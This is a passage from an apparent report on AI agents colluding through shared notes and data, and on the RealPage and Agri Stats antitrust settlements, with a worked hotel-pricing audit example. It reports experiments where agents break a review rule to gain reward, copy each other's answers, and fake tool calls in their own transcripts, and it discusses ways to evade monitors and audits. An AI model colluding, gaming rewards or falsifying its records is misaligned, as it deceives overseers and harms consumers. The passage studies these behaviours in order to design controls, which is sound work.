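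With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both agents succeeded in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment. The prompt advised them to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without that advice, they succeeded in one run of the original experiment and none of the rebuilt one, because they checked the store only at the start, when it was empty. The wording of an ordinary instruction can therefore largely determine whether agents find each other's notes.

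When the researchers made each store private, the agents saved their halves just as often, so they probably weren't writing for anyone else. If so, it would be hard to apply a legal test of what each party intended or could foresee.

### Why the legal tests miss a shared answer

Suppose ten copies of an AI system each post the answer 9.1 on the quiz wiki. An average of their notes would pass the main aggregation tests in the 1996 US antitrust safety zone, because there are ten equal contributors, but it would still reveal the answer. Averaging hides a firm's price because other firms charge different prices, and here every copy posts the same number.

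Frequency is also a poor guide, because an agent looking for an answer needs only one note that contains it. An age limit helps only if it is longer than the time the question stays relevant.

Public access makes the problem worse here because it lets more copies find the answer, although it normally counts in an exchange's favour. The construction statistic itself looks harmless, and is sensitive only because each copy is supposed to answer without help.

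### Restricting shared notes

Four restrictions could still make shared notes less useful for collusion. How well they work depends partly on whether agents coordinate by picking the option that stands out by default or by responding to precedent.

| Restriction | Cause it would act on | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Notes expire | Precedent. Also default salience, if notes disappear before anyone reads them. | Agents that forget their own past |
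| Summaries replace individual notes | Precedent | Pages with the wording removed |
| Fewer agents can write | Both | Models that rarely write |
| Fewer agents share each store | Both | Groups of different sizes, and private stores |

Deleting the wiki's pages after each round would probably change little in the quiz, because seekers read an answer moments after a holder posts it. Each copy also keeps its whole conversation, so a crowded page it has read could still influence it after the page is deleted. Tan and colleagues did not test deleting pages.

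*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested something similar with pairs of agents that checked each other's code. A rule required each agent to see the complete log before accepting the other's work, but messages couldn't exceed 200 characters, so the log never fit. Accepting anyway earned more reward, and both agents learned to do it. In a pilot with five pairs running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Cahyono then stopped the rewards and limited what the agents remembered.

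| What the agents remembered | Both accepted, episodes 1–5 | Both accepted, episodes 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 72% | 72% |
| The last five episodes | 24% | 0% |
| The last two episodes | 0% | Not tested |

Collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. In the main experiment, wiping both agents' memories ended it in all three models tested. Deleting only one type of record (old messages, private reflections or the reasons for past verdicts) left collusion in place in eight of nine combinations of model and record type. These memories were the agents' own, but a shared page could restore what an agent had forgotten. In another of Cahyono's pilots, sellers whose memories had been wiped read the public record of trades and matched the last price. This is weak evidence of collusion because no seller in that market could gain by undercutting.

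In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave groups of three agents a shared text store whose contents gradually decayed. The agents developed ways of managing the store, and patterns in their behaviour outlasted the text. Expiry dates on notes might therefore fail if agents can copy old notes into new ones.

Summarizing earlier notes could make agents less likely to follow precedent, because a summary can hide how many copies posted and how they phrased their notes. When Tan and colleagues showed copies of Gemma pages of planted answers in full sentences, 42 percent later posted their own. When the pages gave the same values as bare numbers, 13 percent did, slightly fewer than the 19 percent who posted after seeing no planted answers. Qwen3-8B posted less after reading full sentences, so summaries may not work for every model.

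A summary of the notes can still give the true answer, depending on how the summary is calculated. If eight notes give the true value of 9.1 and two contain guesses of 6.0 and 7.0, the average is 8.58, which is too far off to count as correct on the quiz, but the most common value is still 9.1. Reporting the most common value might even help the seekers, since Qwen3-4B copies used a true answer 75 percent of the time when another note agreed with it, compared with 54 percent without the extra note. No experiment here replaced a live page with a summary.

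**Write access.** If copies could read the wiki but not write to it, the collusion rate would be zero by definition. The restriction would also have to cover notes left by earlier agents, because a model that rarely writes can still use what others have written. In the arithmetic experiment, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash never saved its half in 100 runs of the original version, so its agents never succeeded. But when Abrahamsson and colleagues put both halves in the store beforehand, the agents found and used them in all 50 runs.

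**Number of agents.** Dividing 128 copies among 64 separate wikis would lower the average collusion rate from 56 to 17 percent, if each pair behaved like the pairs that Tan and colleagues tested. On each wiki, fewer holders could post under any given title, and shorter pages would set less of a precedent. These tests changed the numbers of readers and writers together. Limiting only the readers would reduce how many copies benefit, but each remaining reader could still find everyone's notes.

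The strictest version gives every agent its own store. In both versions of the arithmetic experiment, this reduced GPT-6 Astra's successes to zero, from 49 and 47 runs out of 50. That result was almost inevitable because neither agent had all the numbers it needed to finish alone. The agents could still save and reread their own work. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separate stores unless developers intend agents to share, in which case they recommend recording who wrote each entry.

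### Teamwork through the same notes

Separate stores would also prevent useful cooperation. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) tested teams of agents with a shared directory on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that requires solving unfamiliar problems. Four agents sharing a directory succeeded as often as 16 working alone. On another task, four communicating agents built a smaller program for recognising handwritten digits than the best known human solution.

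Shared notes are useful because an agent can pass on a breakthrough that helps the whole group progress. Such a note is new, specific and the work of one agent, so requiring notes to be older and less detailed would remove what makes it useful. The legal tests can't distinguish it from an answer on the quiz wiki, because the difference is whether the agents are supposed to work alone. A developer therefore has to decide which agents must stay independent, and on which questions, before restricting what they can read.

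Restricting detail can even encourage collusion when agents are supposed to check each other. Under a 200-character limit, agents could not accept good work without breaking the rule. After Cahyono told the colluding pairs that they could exchange complete logs, the agents read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

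## The RealPage and Agri Stats settlements

A settlement with the US Justice Department requires RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, to follow different rules for runtime data and training data. RealPage's products are more specialised than AI agents built on language models, but both get information through training and at runtime.

### How the rent software worked

The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, describes three RealPage products. AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and YieldStar used competing landlords' confidential records, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. The records came from the programs landlords use to collect rent and manage leases. The third product, Lease Rent Options, used figures that landlords typed in, which sometimes included their competitors'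 confidential data.

AIRM uses three trained models. AI Demand predicts whether a prospective tenant will apply for a flat. Before the landlord approves a new rent, AI Supply I predicts whether a current tenant will renew. AI Supply II makes the same prediction after the approval. At runtime, the software combines these predictions with other data to recommend a rent for each floor plan (a group of similar flats in one building).

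The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. It alleged that RealPage and the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive data and to use software that aligned their rents. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software.

Some features of RealPage's software allegedly favoured rent increases. For example, the software calculated a price range from competitors' rents and could recommend a rent above that range but not below it.

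RealPage denies wrongdoing. The settlement includes no admission of guilt and no financial penalty, according to Multifamily Executive's *RealPage, DOJ Reach Settlement Over Revenue Management Software*.

### Court approval and related cases

The Justice Department filed the proposed judgment on November 24, 2025, and received eight public comments. It continued to support the settlement in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026). A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, May 19, 2026).

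The approval did not end the states' claims. North Carolina's attorney general confirmed to WSOC-TV, a Charlotte television station, that the state's own case was continuing. A group of states has also asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement makes their claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

Renters had brought separate class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

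### The main data rules

The table summarises the rules in the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) and compares them with the factors that competition authorities use. "Other owners" are those that don't own the building the software is pricing.

| Subject | Rule | Closest legal factor | Departure from the usual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | No nonpublic data from other owners, with narrow exceptions | Public availability | Old data is not treated more leniently. |
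| Age of training data | At least 12 months old and not from an active lease | Age | The minimum is a fixed number. |
| Rents in training | Other owners' rents may train only AI Supply II | Subject matter | The rule limits what the data is for. |
| Place | Models may identify only nationwide effects, or statewide effects for AIRM's three models | Granularity | The rule limits what a model can learn, as well as how RealPage filters the data. |
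| Disclosure | The pricing software may not show users other owners' nonpublic data | Recipients | Aggregation, anonymisation and age make no difference. |
| Synthetic curves | Different owners in one urban area may not share a curve | None | The curve contains no landlord's private data. |

Most of these rules took effect 180 days after the court accepted RealPage's promise to comply, so RealPage did not have to wait for final approval to change its software.

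### Runtime data

The runtime ban follows from the impact statement's principle that firms should not set prices using insight from competitors' nonpublic, sensitive data. Because the ban covers even old data, nobody has to work out how old the data must be before landlords can no longer use it to coordinate.

The software can still use competitors' advertised rents but not their private discounts, which leaves landlords in a similar position to the Danish concrete plants before the newsletter. How much that protects renters depends on how often tenants pay less than the advertised rent.

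The RealPage settlement defines public data broadly enough to include a rent that a landlord quotes to any "natural person" who reasonably appears to be looking for a flat, even if the landlord doesn't publish it. An AI agent is not a natural person, so a quote given only to an agent posing as a renter would not count as public under this part of the definition. The European Commission took a stricter view of what counts as public when it considered petrol prices on roadside boards.

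The judgment allows two exceptions to the runtime ban. One covers new buildings that lack the two years of records the software needs. If the owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use another owner's data, but only from outside the new building's Core-Based Statistical Area, a federally defined urban area with its surrounding commuter counties. RealPage can't use the same outside data for different owners in one area, and must stop using it once the building has two years of its own records.

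The settlement also lets RealPage keep some data from landlord surveys it conducted before September 30, 2024. The Department of Justice allowed this to avoid disrupting parts of the software that it considered harmless. Because the cutoff date is fixed, this data gets older every month, whereas newer records keep becoming usable under a rolling 12-month limit.

A larger gap is that the judgment's definition of other owners' data excludes anything a landlord types into the software about a competitor. If a competing landlord mentions giving new tenants two months free, the runtime ban doesn't stop the software from using that to price the first landlord's own flats. RealPage still can't pass the information on to other landlords, and the landlords' conversation could itself break antitrust law.

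In the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the lawyer David Fisher warns that this exception could make the rule ineffective where a few landlords dominate a market. His concern is justified for runtime data. He also believes RealPage can train its models on such entries, but the proposed judgment prohibits this.

Fisher points out another ambiguity in the judgment. Suppose landlords A and B use RealPage's pricing software, while landlord C uses only the company's benchmarking service, which compares a building's performance with others. The judgment is meant to stop the software from using B's or C's private data to price A's flats. But its definitions could be read to bar only the use of C's data, because A and B are both customers of the pricing software, and that would leave much of the alleged data sharing in place.

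Fisher thinks the stricter reading is probably correct. The Justice Department's explanation supports that reading, since it says recommendations would rely only on an owner's own nonpublic data and on public data. The definition also has the opposite problem. It refers to owners of buildings that receive software recommendations, so a literal reader might conclude that it leaves out C. Under the judgment, the court must interpret the terms in line with their purpose of restoring competition, which should help with both problems.

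### Training data

The 12-month limit reflects the usual length of a US lease. Data from an active lease can show what a competitor is earning now and when an apartment might return to the market. Suppose a tenant signs a 15-month lease on January 1, 2026. The record is a year old on January 1, 2027, but RealPage can't use it for training until the lease ends three months later.

RealPage can also use a backup of its database that is at least 16 months old when it puts the model into service. The judgment treats every lease in such a backup as inactive, even though a two-year lease signed just before the backup could have almost eight months left. The Department of Justice accepted this because only about 7 percent of leases run longer than 12 months.

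Whether the 12-month minimum age for data is strict depends on whether it is compared with the length of leases or with how often prices are updated. Under the EU's test, records of 12-month leases could stay sensitive for several years. But AIRM can update its recommendations daily, so 12 months can cover about 365 pricing decisions. The older data can still show long-standing habits, such as cutting rents every winter.

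The rule on rents is narrower and bars only some uses. RealPage may use other owners' rents to train AI Supply II, because that model predicts how tenants respond to a renewal offer and that prediction requires the rent offered, but it may not use them to calculate a market rent or rank a building against its competitors. A developer could restrict an AI agent in a similar way, by limiting each source of data to the task that needs it.

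The Department of Justice allowed statewide effects in AIRM's three existing models because states tend to be larger than the local rental markets in its complaint. Rhode Island is an exception because the Providence urban area covers the whole state and part of Massachusetts, so a model limited to Rhode Island would cover only part of that market. The District of Columbia, which the judgment counts as a state, is another exception because Washington's rental market extends into Virginia and Maryland. Any future model trained on other owners' private data may identify only nationwide effects.

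RealPage must retrain models that don't meet these rules, since deleting the old records would not change a finished model.

### Shared curves and software features

The rule on synthetic curves goes furthest beyond traditional information exchange. When a building has too little history, RealPage can use an invented curve, made without transaction records or nonpublic data, to estimate how demand responds to rent. Tests of data age, detail and aggregation can't be applied to such a curve. But if two competing landlords use the same one, the software may recommend similar increases to both, even though neither has learned anything about the other. The judgment therefore requires different curves for different owners in the same urban area.

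This is one of the few parts of the settlement that directly address a shared pricing rule, but the same trained model can still serve every landlord in a city. The judgment also doesn't require the separate curves to differ by any minimum amount, so two nearly identical curves might comply.

Other clauses change how the software works. Landlords must be able to let recommendations fall below the price range by the same percentage that they can rise above it. In the earlier example, software that can go 10 percent above $2,200, to $2,420, must also be able to go 10 percent below $1,800, to $1,620. Landlords must set their own limits for accepting recommendations automatically. When a floor plan reaches its target occupancy, the software may use only that building's information to raise the recommended rent.

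RealPage's settlement bars it from rewarding landlords for accepting its recommendations or making the recommendations harder to reject. It therefore can't cut off landlords that override its software, which is how the supplier in Harrington and Ortner's model treats such customers.

A court-appointed monitor, paid by RealPage, can inspect the software's code and documents showing how RealPage trains its models. The monitor serves for three years, extendable by 18 months, while the judgment normally lasts seven years. The monitor's reports are confidential except in legal proceedings or where the law requires disclosure, so renters may never learn the findings.

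### Arguments about the settlement

Critics' main objection is that limiting data doesn't stop software from coordinating prices. Fisher imagines RealPage recommending an arbitrary 20 percent increase to every client in a market. A landlord charging $2,000 would get a recommendation of $2,400. Knowing that competitors probably got similar advice, the landlord might feel safe charging $2,200. The software would have raised rents without any private data, even though nobody followed its recommendation exactly. Fisher therefore considers the gap between recommended and actual rents more informative than the share of recommendations that landlords accept.

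Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, similarly told Common Dreams, "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" Experiments with language-model agents support part of this concern, since the agents kept prices high using only their rivals' posted prices. The experiments did not test RealPage's software or these restrictions.

The American Antitrust Institute also worries that year-old, statewide data could make the software slower to notice falling local demand and to recommend lower rents. Fisher cites a study by Calder-Wang and Kim, which found that apartment rents fell faster in weak markets where more landlords used pricing software. RealPage could partly make up for the lost data with current public figures from the Census Bureau or Zillow. But the better those figures replace the private data, the less the training limits will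 change what the software recommends.

RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, told Multifamily Executive that the settlement gives the company and its customers certainty, avoids a long lawsuit, and confirms that the company's earlier and planned product changes are legal. RealPage had already let customers remove nonpublic data from rent calculations, so some of the settlement's rules may have changed little in practice.

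The Justice Department argued that the settlement avoids the time, expense and uncertainty of a trial. It told the court that the deal fully resolves its concerns, according to Perlman (2026) in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*. If the department later concludes from rents that the deal fell short, it can ask the court for further restrictions within five years of the judgment's entry, but it would have to show a reasonable probability that the judgment had not fully fixed the alleged violations.

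### How the limits spread to a landlord

The RealPage judgment has already become a standard for other companies. In July 2026, the Justice Department filed a *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) against Willow Bridge, one of the landlords in the case. It would bar Willow Bridge from training its own pricing software on outsiders' nonpublic data, however old, and from pooling rents or occupancy figures from buildings it manages for different owners.

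These rules are stricter than RealPage's, but Willow Bridge may still use any pricing software that meets the RealPage judgment. So it can buy software that a vendor trained on a competitor's 13-month-old expired lease, even though it can't train its own software on that lease.

The proposed judgment also covers information that never enters a pricing product. Willow Bridge employees may not use outsiders' nonpublic data to set rents, whether it comes from a phone call, a chat message or a shared file such as a Google document. An AI agent that set rents for the company would presumably have to follow the same rule for data it found in shared files.

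### Agri Stats and access for buyers

Agri Stats collected detailed figures from competing meat processors and sold them reports comparing their performance. It did not sell the reports to the restaurants and grocers that bought their meat. The Justice Department sued Agri Stats in 2023, alleging that chicken, pork and turkey processors used the reports to coordinate prices and output.

The May 2026 settlement lets Agri Stats keep issuing reports but limits their content, their level of detail and the age of their figures. Agri Stats must also make most of the information available to buyers. These terms are closer to the traditional tests of age, detail and recipients than those of the RealPage settlement, which bars RealPage from showing landlords other owners' private data in its pricing software at all.

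Access to the data could help a grocer negotiate, for example by showing that a processor's quote is well above the industry average. But a processor can learn more than a grocer from the same total, because it can subtract its own sales to find its competitors' combined sales. As with the Danish newsletter, limits on how recent and detailed the data can be are still needed even when buyers have access.

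### State laws and a federal bill

States can still impose stricter rules than the RealPage judgment does. California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, covers pricing tools in every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method, used by two or more people, that uses competitor data to influence a price. The data doesn't have to be nonpublic or recent, so the definition could cover an AI agent that two shops use to track each other's posted prices.

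California's AB 325 prohibits using such a tool as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or coercing another person into adopting its recommendations. The law covers tools that use a wide range of data, but its application depends on how people use them, whereas the RealPage judgment bans certain inputs outright.

New York's law on rent algorithms, in force since December 15, 2025, applies only to housing. It targets software that collects rents or similar information from several landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or occupancy levels. The law counts training an algorithm on this information as analysis, and it covers historical as well as current rents. Following RealPage's 12-month limit might therefore not be enough to comply in New York. The company challenged the law in federal court in November 2025, arguing that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

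Senator Amy Klobuchar's bill, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, would prohibit pricing algorithms "trained with nonpublic competitor data", while the RealPage judgment allows such training once the data is old enough. The ban would be simpler to state than RealPage's age and geographic limits, but it would not cover a model that learned to match rivals' price increases from their advertised prices.

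## Writing and checking a data restriction for a group of agents

Suppose five hotels in a town each use an AI agent to set room prices. Once a day, each agent sets prices for that night and every later date on sale. All five agents run on the same language model but have separate prompts and memories. Every morning, a benchmarking service that collects the hotels' booking records sends all five agents a file of the results. The competition authority wants the agents to price independently, and the hotels want to keep as much of the data as they can. All figures in this example are illustrative.

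### Deciding on each kind of data

The hotels' engineers wouldn't know which data a ban on "sensitive data" covered, so the restriction has to address each kind separately. The table covers the file and some data that reaches the agents or their model in other ways. The agents make one pricing decision a day, so a figure's age in days is also its age in decisions.

| Data | Age in decisions | Other hotels in each figure | Recipients | Purpose | Decision |
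|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices guests paid, by hotel | 1 | 1 | The five hotels | Comparing performance | Remove |
| The town's average price and occupancy | 1 | 4 | The five hotels | Comparing performance | Replace with an average of 20 other hotels in the region, 90 days after the stay |
| Bookings for future nights, by hotel | 1 | 1 | The five hotels | Forecasting demand | Remove |
| Online searches for rooms in the town | 1 | None | Any subscriber | Forecasting demand | Keep |
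| Posted prices | Under 1 | 1 | Anyone | Matching rivals' offers | Keep until tested |
| Faults and security warnings | Under 1 | 1 | The five hotels and their software suppliers | Repairing systems | Keep, on a fixed form |
| Past bookings for training | At least 365 | 4 | The model's vendor | Predicting cancellations | Keep for that task only |

The town average combines five hotels, but each hotel can subtract its own figures to get the average of the other four. The limits of 20 hotels and 90 days are only starting values for the tests below.

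The restriction should measure a booking's age from the night of the stay, because the hotel may still be selling rooms for that night months after the guest booked.

A manager may have a good reason to compare the hotel with others, and the benchmarking service could send that comparison to the manager instead of the agent. But the manager could then paste it into the agent's prompt. The rule should therefore cover every route by which the agent can get the data:

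*A pricing agent may not receive, through a prompt, memory, file or tool, any figure based on other hotels' nonpublic bookings, unless the figure combines at least 20 other hotels and every stay in it ended at least 90 days ago.*

A separate clause would limit training and require retraining any model trained in breach of it, as in the RealPage settlement. Even with both clauses, the five agents would still share a model, so the authority also needs to test what prices they set.

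### Measuring what the feed reveals

One test is how much the feed helps a hotel predict a rival's next price:

1. Choose a hotel that receives the feed and a rival whose price it might want to know.
2. Build a forecast from everything the first hotel already has, including posted prices, its own records and the shared model.
3. Forecast the price that the rival's guests will actually pay, discounts included, on days that played no part in building the forecast.
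4. Add the feed, rebuild the forecast and compare the errors.

prediction gain = 1 − (error with the feed / error without it)

If the typical error falls from €8 to €5, the gain is 38 percent. Five hotels make 20 pairs of recipient and rival. The authority should look at the largest gain among these pairs, because an average could hide one badly exposed hotel. It should also have one simulated hotel secretly cut its corporate rate and count the days until the others could tell that someone had cut a rate.

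In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) made a similar comparison between pricing agents, using a Granger causality test to check whether one agent's past prices improved a forecast of another's. In five of six markets with three GPT-5 agents, each agent's past prices helped forecast those of both other agents. This shows only that the agents responded to each other, which competing sellers also do.

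### Measuring the effect on prices

The authority can then run the five agents in a simulated market with different versions of the feed. The simulation needs a rule for how guests choose. Garra sets out the one behind most of the language-model pricing experiments. Applied to the hotels, each hotel's share of potential guests is

s = e^((a − p)/μ) / (1 + the sum of e^((a − p)/μ) over all five hotels)

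Here p is a hotel's price, a is what a room is worth to guests, and μ measures how little they care about price differences. The 1 represents guests who stay away. Suppose a is €120, μ is €15 and each occupied room costs the hotel c = €60. Garra derives the two price benchmarks for two sellers, and the same steps for five give

competitive price = c + μ / (1 − s)

monopoly price = c + μ / (1 − 5s)

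The share s itself depends on the price, so a computer has to solve each equation. The competitive price is €79 and the monopoly price is €126. Each version of the feed should face the same simulated demand, so that a lucky week doesn't look like an effect of the data. The results might look like this:

| Version of the feed | Typical prediction error | Prediction gain | Average price | Price index |
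|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily figures for each hotel | €5.00 | 38% | €108 | 0.62 |
| Daily town average | €6.80 | 15% | €106 | 0.57 |
| Regional average, 90 days old | €7.70 | 4% | €104 | 0.53 |
| No feed | €8.00 | 0% | €104 | 0.53 |

The regional average would pass a 5 percent limit on prediction gain, but prices would still be more than halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The agents can still see posted prices and still share a model. A shared model can also make the prediction test easier to pass. If every agent opens at the same price, as Lee's Gemini agents did, a rival with this information can predict the opening price perfectly, so no feed can improve the forecast.

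A harmless feed can also fail the prediction test. Data on local wages and energy bills would help a hotel predict its rivals' prices even if all five were competing hard.

In this example, restricting the feed further would achieve nothing. The authority's next step would be either to have the hotels use different models or to hide posted prices from all five agents, since hiding them from only one can raise prices.

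### Choosing a limit

The authority should decide before the test how high a price index it will accept, say 0.10. It can then choose the least restrictive version of the feed that meets this limit, allowing for chance. If the index varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 20 runs has a margin of error of about 0.13, which is larger than the limit. About 140 runs would bring the margin down to 0.05. An average of 0.04 would then pass, because the top of its range, 0.09, is below 0.10.

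Finding no significant difference between two feeds is not enough. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (Tadigotla, 2026) describes an experiment that could serve as a template. Two Q-learning sellers saw each other's prices either one or four rounds late, and could change their own prices every round or every third round. The study also varied whether costs fell and whether the sellers were alike, for a total of 16 conditions. Each condition had 60 simulated markets and used the same 60 random seeds.

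Buyers were worse off than under competitive pricing in all 16 conditions, by 0.12 to 0.33 on the study's scale of consumer benefit. Across the eight pairs of conditions that differed only in the age of the feed, the older feed improved the average result by only about 0.014. Tadigotla also found no significant sign that the effect of age depended on how often sellers repriced, but warns that the data still allows for a meaningful effect in either direction.

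A four-round delay was probably too short to matter much. When the sellers are alike and costs are constant, this market is the one Calvano and colleagues used. With the study's discount factor of 0.95, the detection formula implies coordination on the monopoly price could survive a delay of about 18 rounds. For the hotels, the authority should therefore test a wide range of data ages, such as 7, 30, 90 and 365 days, and repeat the tests when the vendor updates the model or the agents start repricing more often.

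### Records for checking compliance

The authority can't check these limits later unless the hotels and their suppliers keep suitable records.

| Record | What to keep | What it helps an auditor check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Source, date of the stay, date of arrival and contributors to each figure | Age and aggregation |
| Training | Base model, data and resulting weights for each training run | Whether restricted bookings went into the model |
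| Prompts | Full text with times, including standing instructions and pasted figures | Whether staff supplied restricted data by hand |
| Memory and tools | Everything each agent read or wrote, and when | Whether agents passed data to each other |
| Prices | Each price, the sales it produced, the room's cost and any random choice between prices | Whether the hotel priced competitively |

Idowu and colleagues recommend building such logs into a system from the start and combining triggered audits with random ones, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. An auditor could also replay a past decision, for example by taking the prompt from a day in May, deleting the town average and asking the same model for a price again. The auditor would need to repeat this enough times to average out the model's randomness. This works only if the vendor has kept the model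 version the hotel used in May.

The agents must not be able to edit the logs. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) suggests using signed tool outputs or logs that nobody can change once they are written. It notes that in the OpenAI message-board incident, METR found that agents had faked tool calls in their own transcripts.

Even complete logs would not show an outside auditor a phone call between two managers, or everything the model learned about pricing before the hotels began using it. The auditor might also miss a message hidden in an ordinary-looking note. An auditor with access to only one hotel's records could not tell what the other four agents saw. If all five agents raise their prices on the same day, the logs may not show whether they were coordinating or had learned the same habit from the same training data. Idowu and colleagues consider this the fundamental difficulty in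 monitoring AI agents for collusion.

### What the restriction would cost

Removing rivals' future bookings would make demand harder to forecast. Suppose a hotel has unusually many bookings for a weekend in October. If the other hotels do too, there is probably a conference in town, and the hotel should schedule more staff. If they don't, the hotel may just have been lucky. The OECD says sharing information about total demand can help firms match supply to it, with fewer shortages and smaller price spikes.

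Customers don't always benefit from better forecasts, though. The OECD adds that they sometimes gain when uncertain firms supply too much and prices fall. Data on demand and spare capacity can also encourage new firms to invest. The hotels' rule would not prevent such investment, because it covers only pricing agents, and a company considering a sixth hotel could still buy the figures.

The authority can measure the loss with the same simulations by comparing how well each hotel forecasts its own bookings with and without the feed. If the town's total bookings turn out to be useful for staffing, a separate tool could use them to plan shifts without passing them to the pricing agent. The hotel would have to keep the staffing plan from the pricing agent too, since a heavily staffed shift would reveal that the tool forecasts a busy weekend.

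The limits on age and aggregation would be harmful if they applied to faults and security warnings. If a hacker breaks into one hotel's booking system, the other four need to know at once, and an average over 20 hotels would hide which software had the flaw. The closest parallel in the OECD's note is finance, where firms that share data on operations and risks help keep the financial system stable. But a warning can leak commercial information, such as the fact that 40 rooms are empty tonight. A fixed form with spaces only for the software, its version, the time and the repair would prevent most such leaks.

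### Where data limits fit among other controls

Idowu and colleagues sort the measures that people use against collusion into five groups and suggest an AI version of each.

| Group | Version for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Sanctions | Penalties in an agent's reward, or loss of tools and market access |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first agent to report collusion |
| Monitoring and auditing | Logs, statistical screening and random audits |
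| Market design | Delayed or aggregated data, limits on messages, a mix of models |
| Governance | Documentation of training data, independent oversight, gradual deployment |

Data limits therefore belong to market design, which tries to make coordination difficult in the first place. Idowu and colleagues cite a human precedent, a 2016 case in which container shipping companies had been signalling price rises through public announcements. The European Commission made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions but did not fine them.

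They warn that agents might get around such limits by coordinating through the timing or order of their actions. Restrictions on messages could also make it harder for an agent to report collusion. The authority may therefore want some controls on the agents' behaviour that apply whatever data they have. Reading the agents' stated reasoning would not be enough, because Lee and Park found across nine language models that it does not reliably reveal collusion.

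### Auditing prices for regret

A seller's regret is the extra profit it could have earned by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. A seller that competes as hard as it can should have little regret, but a colluding seller should have a lot because it keeps passing up the profit from undercutting its rivals.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, base an audit on calibrated regret, also called swap regret. It considers every rule for replacing the prices a seller charged, such as "whenever the price was €110, charge €95 instead", and picks the most profitable:

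calibrated regret = the largest average of (profit at the replacement price − profit at the actual price)

In the simulated town, suppose all five hotels charge €104, the average price with the restricted feed. For every 100 potential guests, each hotel earns about €820 a night. A hotel that charged €86 while the others stayed at €104 would earn about €1,130, so the regret for each hotel charging €104 is about €300. At the competitive price of €79, the regret would be zero. The audit could therefore catch high prices that the prediction test missed.

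A weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned. Suppose a hotel charges €110 on 60 days and €80 on 40 days. Charging €95 would have earned €300 more on each of the 60 days but €500 less on each of the 40. Charging €95 every day would therefore have reduced profit by an average of €20 a day, so the hotel might pass a test based on this measure, even though replacing only the €110 price with €95 would have raised profit by an average of €180 a day. Hartline and colleagues show that two sellers can both pass the weaker test while keeping their prices above the competitive level.

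The auditor needs each price, the resulting sales and the probabilities the algorithm used to choose among prices. An earlier version of the audit worked only if the seller tried each possible price at least sometimes. The 2025 version assumes the highest regret consistent with the data, so a seller that avoids some prices can still pass if its records are good enough.

The main practical problem is the amount of data. A theorem in *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives a number of rounds that is enough to pass sellers with regret up to r and fail those with regret above 2r. That number is proportional to

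(kP / (wr))² × log(k / δ)

In the formula, k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest price, w is the lowest probability with which the seller tries any price, and δ is the accepted chance of error. Suppose a hotel has 10 possible prices up to €150 and tries each at least 5 percent of the time. For the audit to fail a hotel whose regret is just over €3 per potential guest, as it is at €104, r must be €1.50. If we accept a 5 percent chance of error and ignore the constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, the formula gives about 2 billion rounds, and the hotels produce one round a day. A real audit might need far less data, because the theorem has to cover the worst case. But Hartline and colleagues think their method suits online markets with very frequent sales.

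Another weakness is that an auditor who doesn't know what a room costs the hotel has to pass any hotel whose prices would be competitive at some plausible cost. A price of €104 would be competitive if each room cost about €86, so a hotel with a true cost of €60 could pass unless the auditor knew that €86 was implausible. In simulations, Hartline and colleagues found that Q-learning sellers with high prices failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely but passed when the range of possible costs was too wide. They suggest that suppliers of pricing software could be required to log the costs their clients enter.

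Regret also provides an argument against very broad data bans. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove that, for a broad class of learning algorithms, there are games in which the algorithms can't reach low calibrated regret without generating information that helps them earn more than the best fixed action would. They conclude that rules aimed at suppressing all valuable information between algorithms would also rule out algorithms that compete well. This is a reason not to demand complete independence, but it doesn't count against removing the hotels' feed, because the proof concerns information that arises from the players' own moves in specially constructed games.

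### Training agents to follow a rule

A developer can also train agents to behave differently instead of changing what they see. Luo and colleagues did this with a method called PROVE, in a test environment that Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang introduced in 2026. As in Cahyono's experiment, two agents check each other's work and may accept it only after receiving the complete log. They do this over ten episodes. The logs are usually 3,000–17,000 characters long, and an agent can send only about 1,000 characters per episode, so the agents should always reject the work.

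The rewards encourage agents to break the rule. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches whether the work was actually correct. The work is correct about 87 percent of the time, so accepting it unseen earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earns 1.3. Agents that follow the rule repeatedly get feedback that they were wrong. In the original study, the agents colluded, meaning both accepted without the log, at least once in 93.6 percent of runs across ten models.

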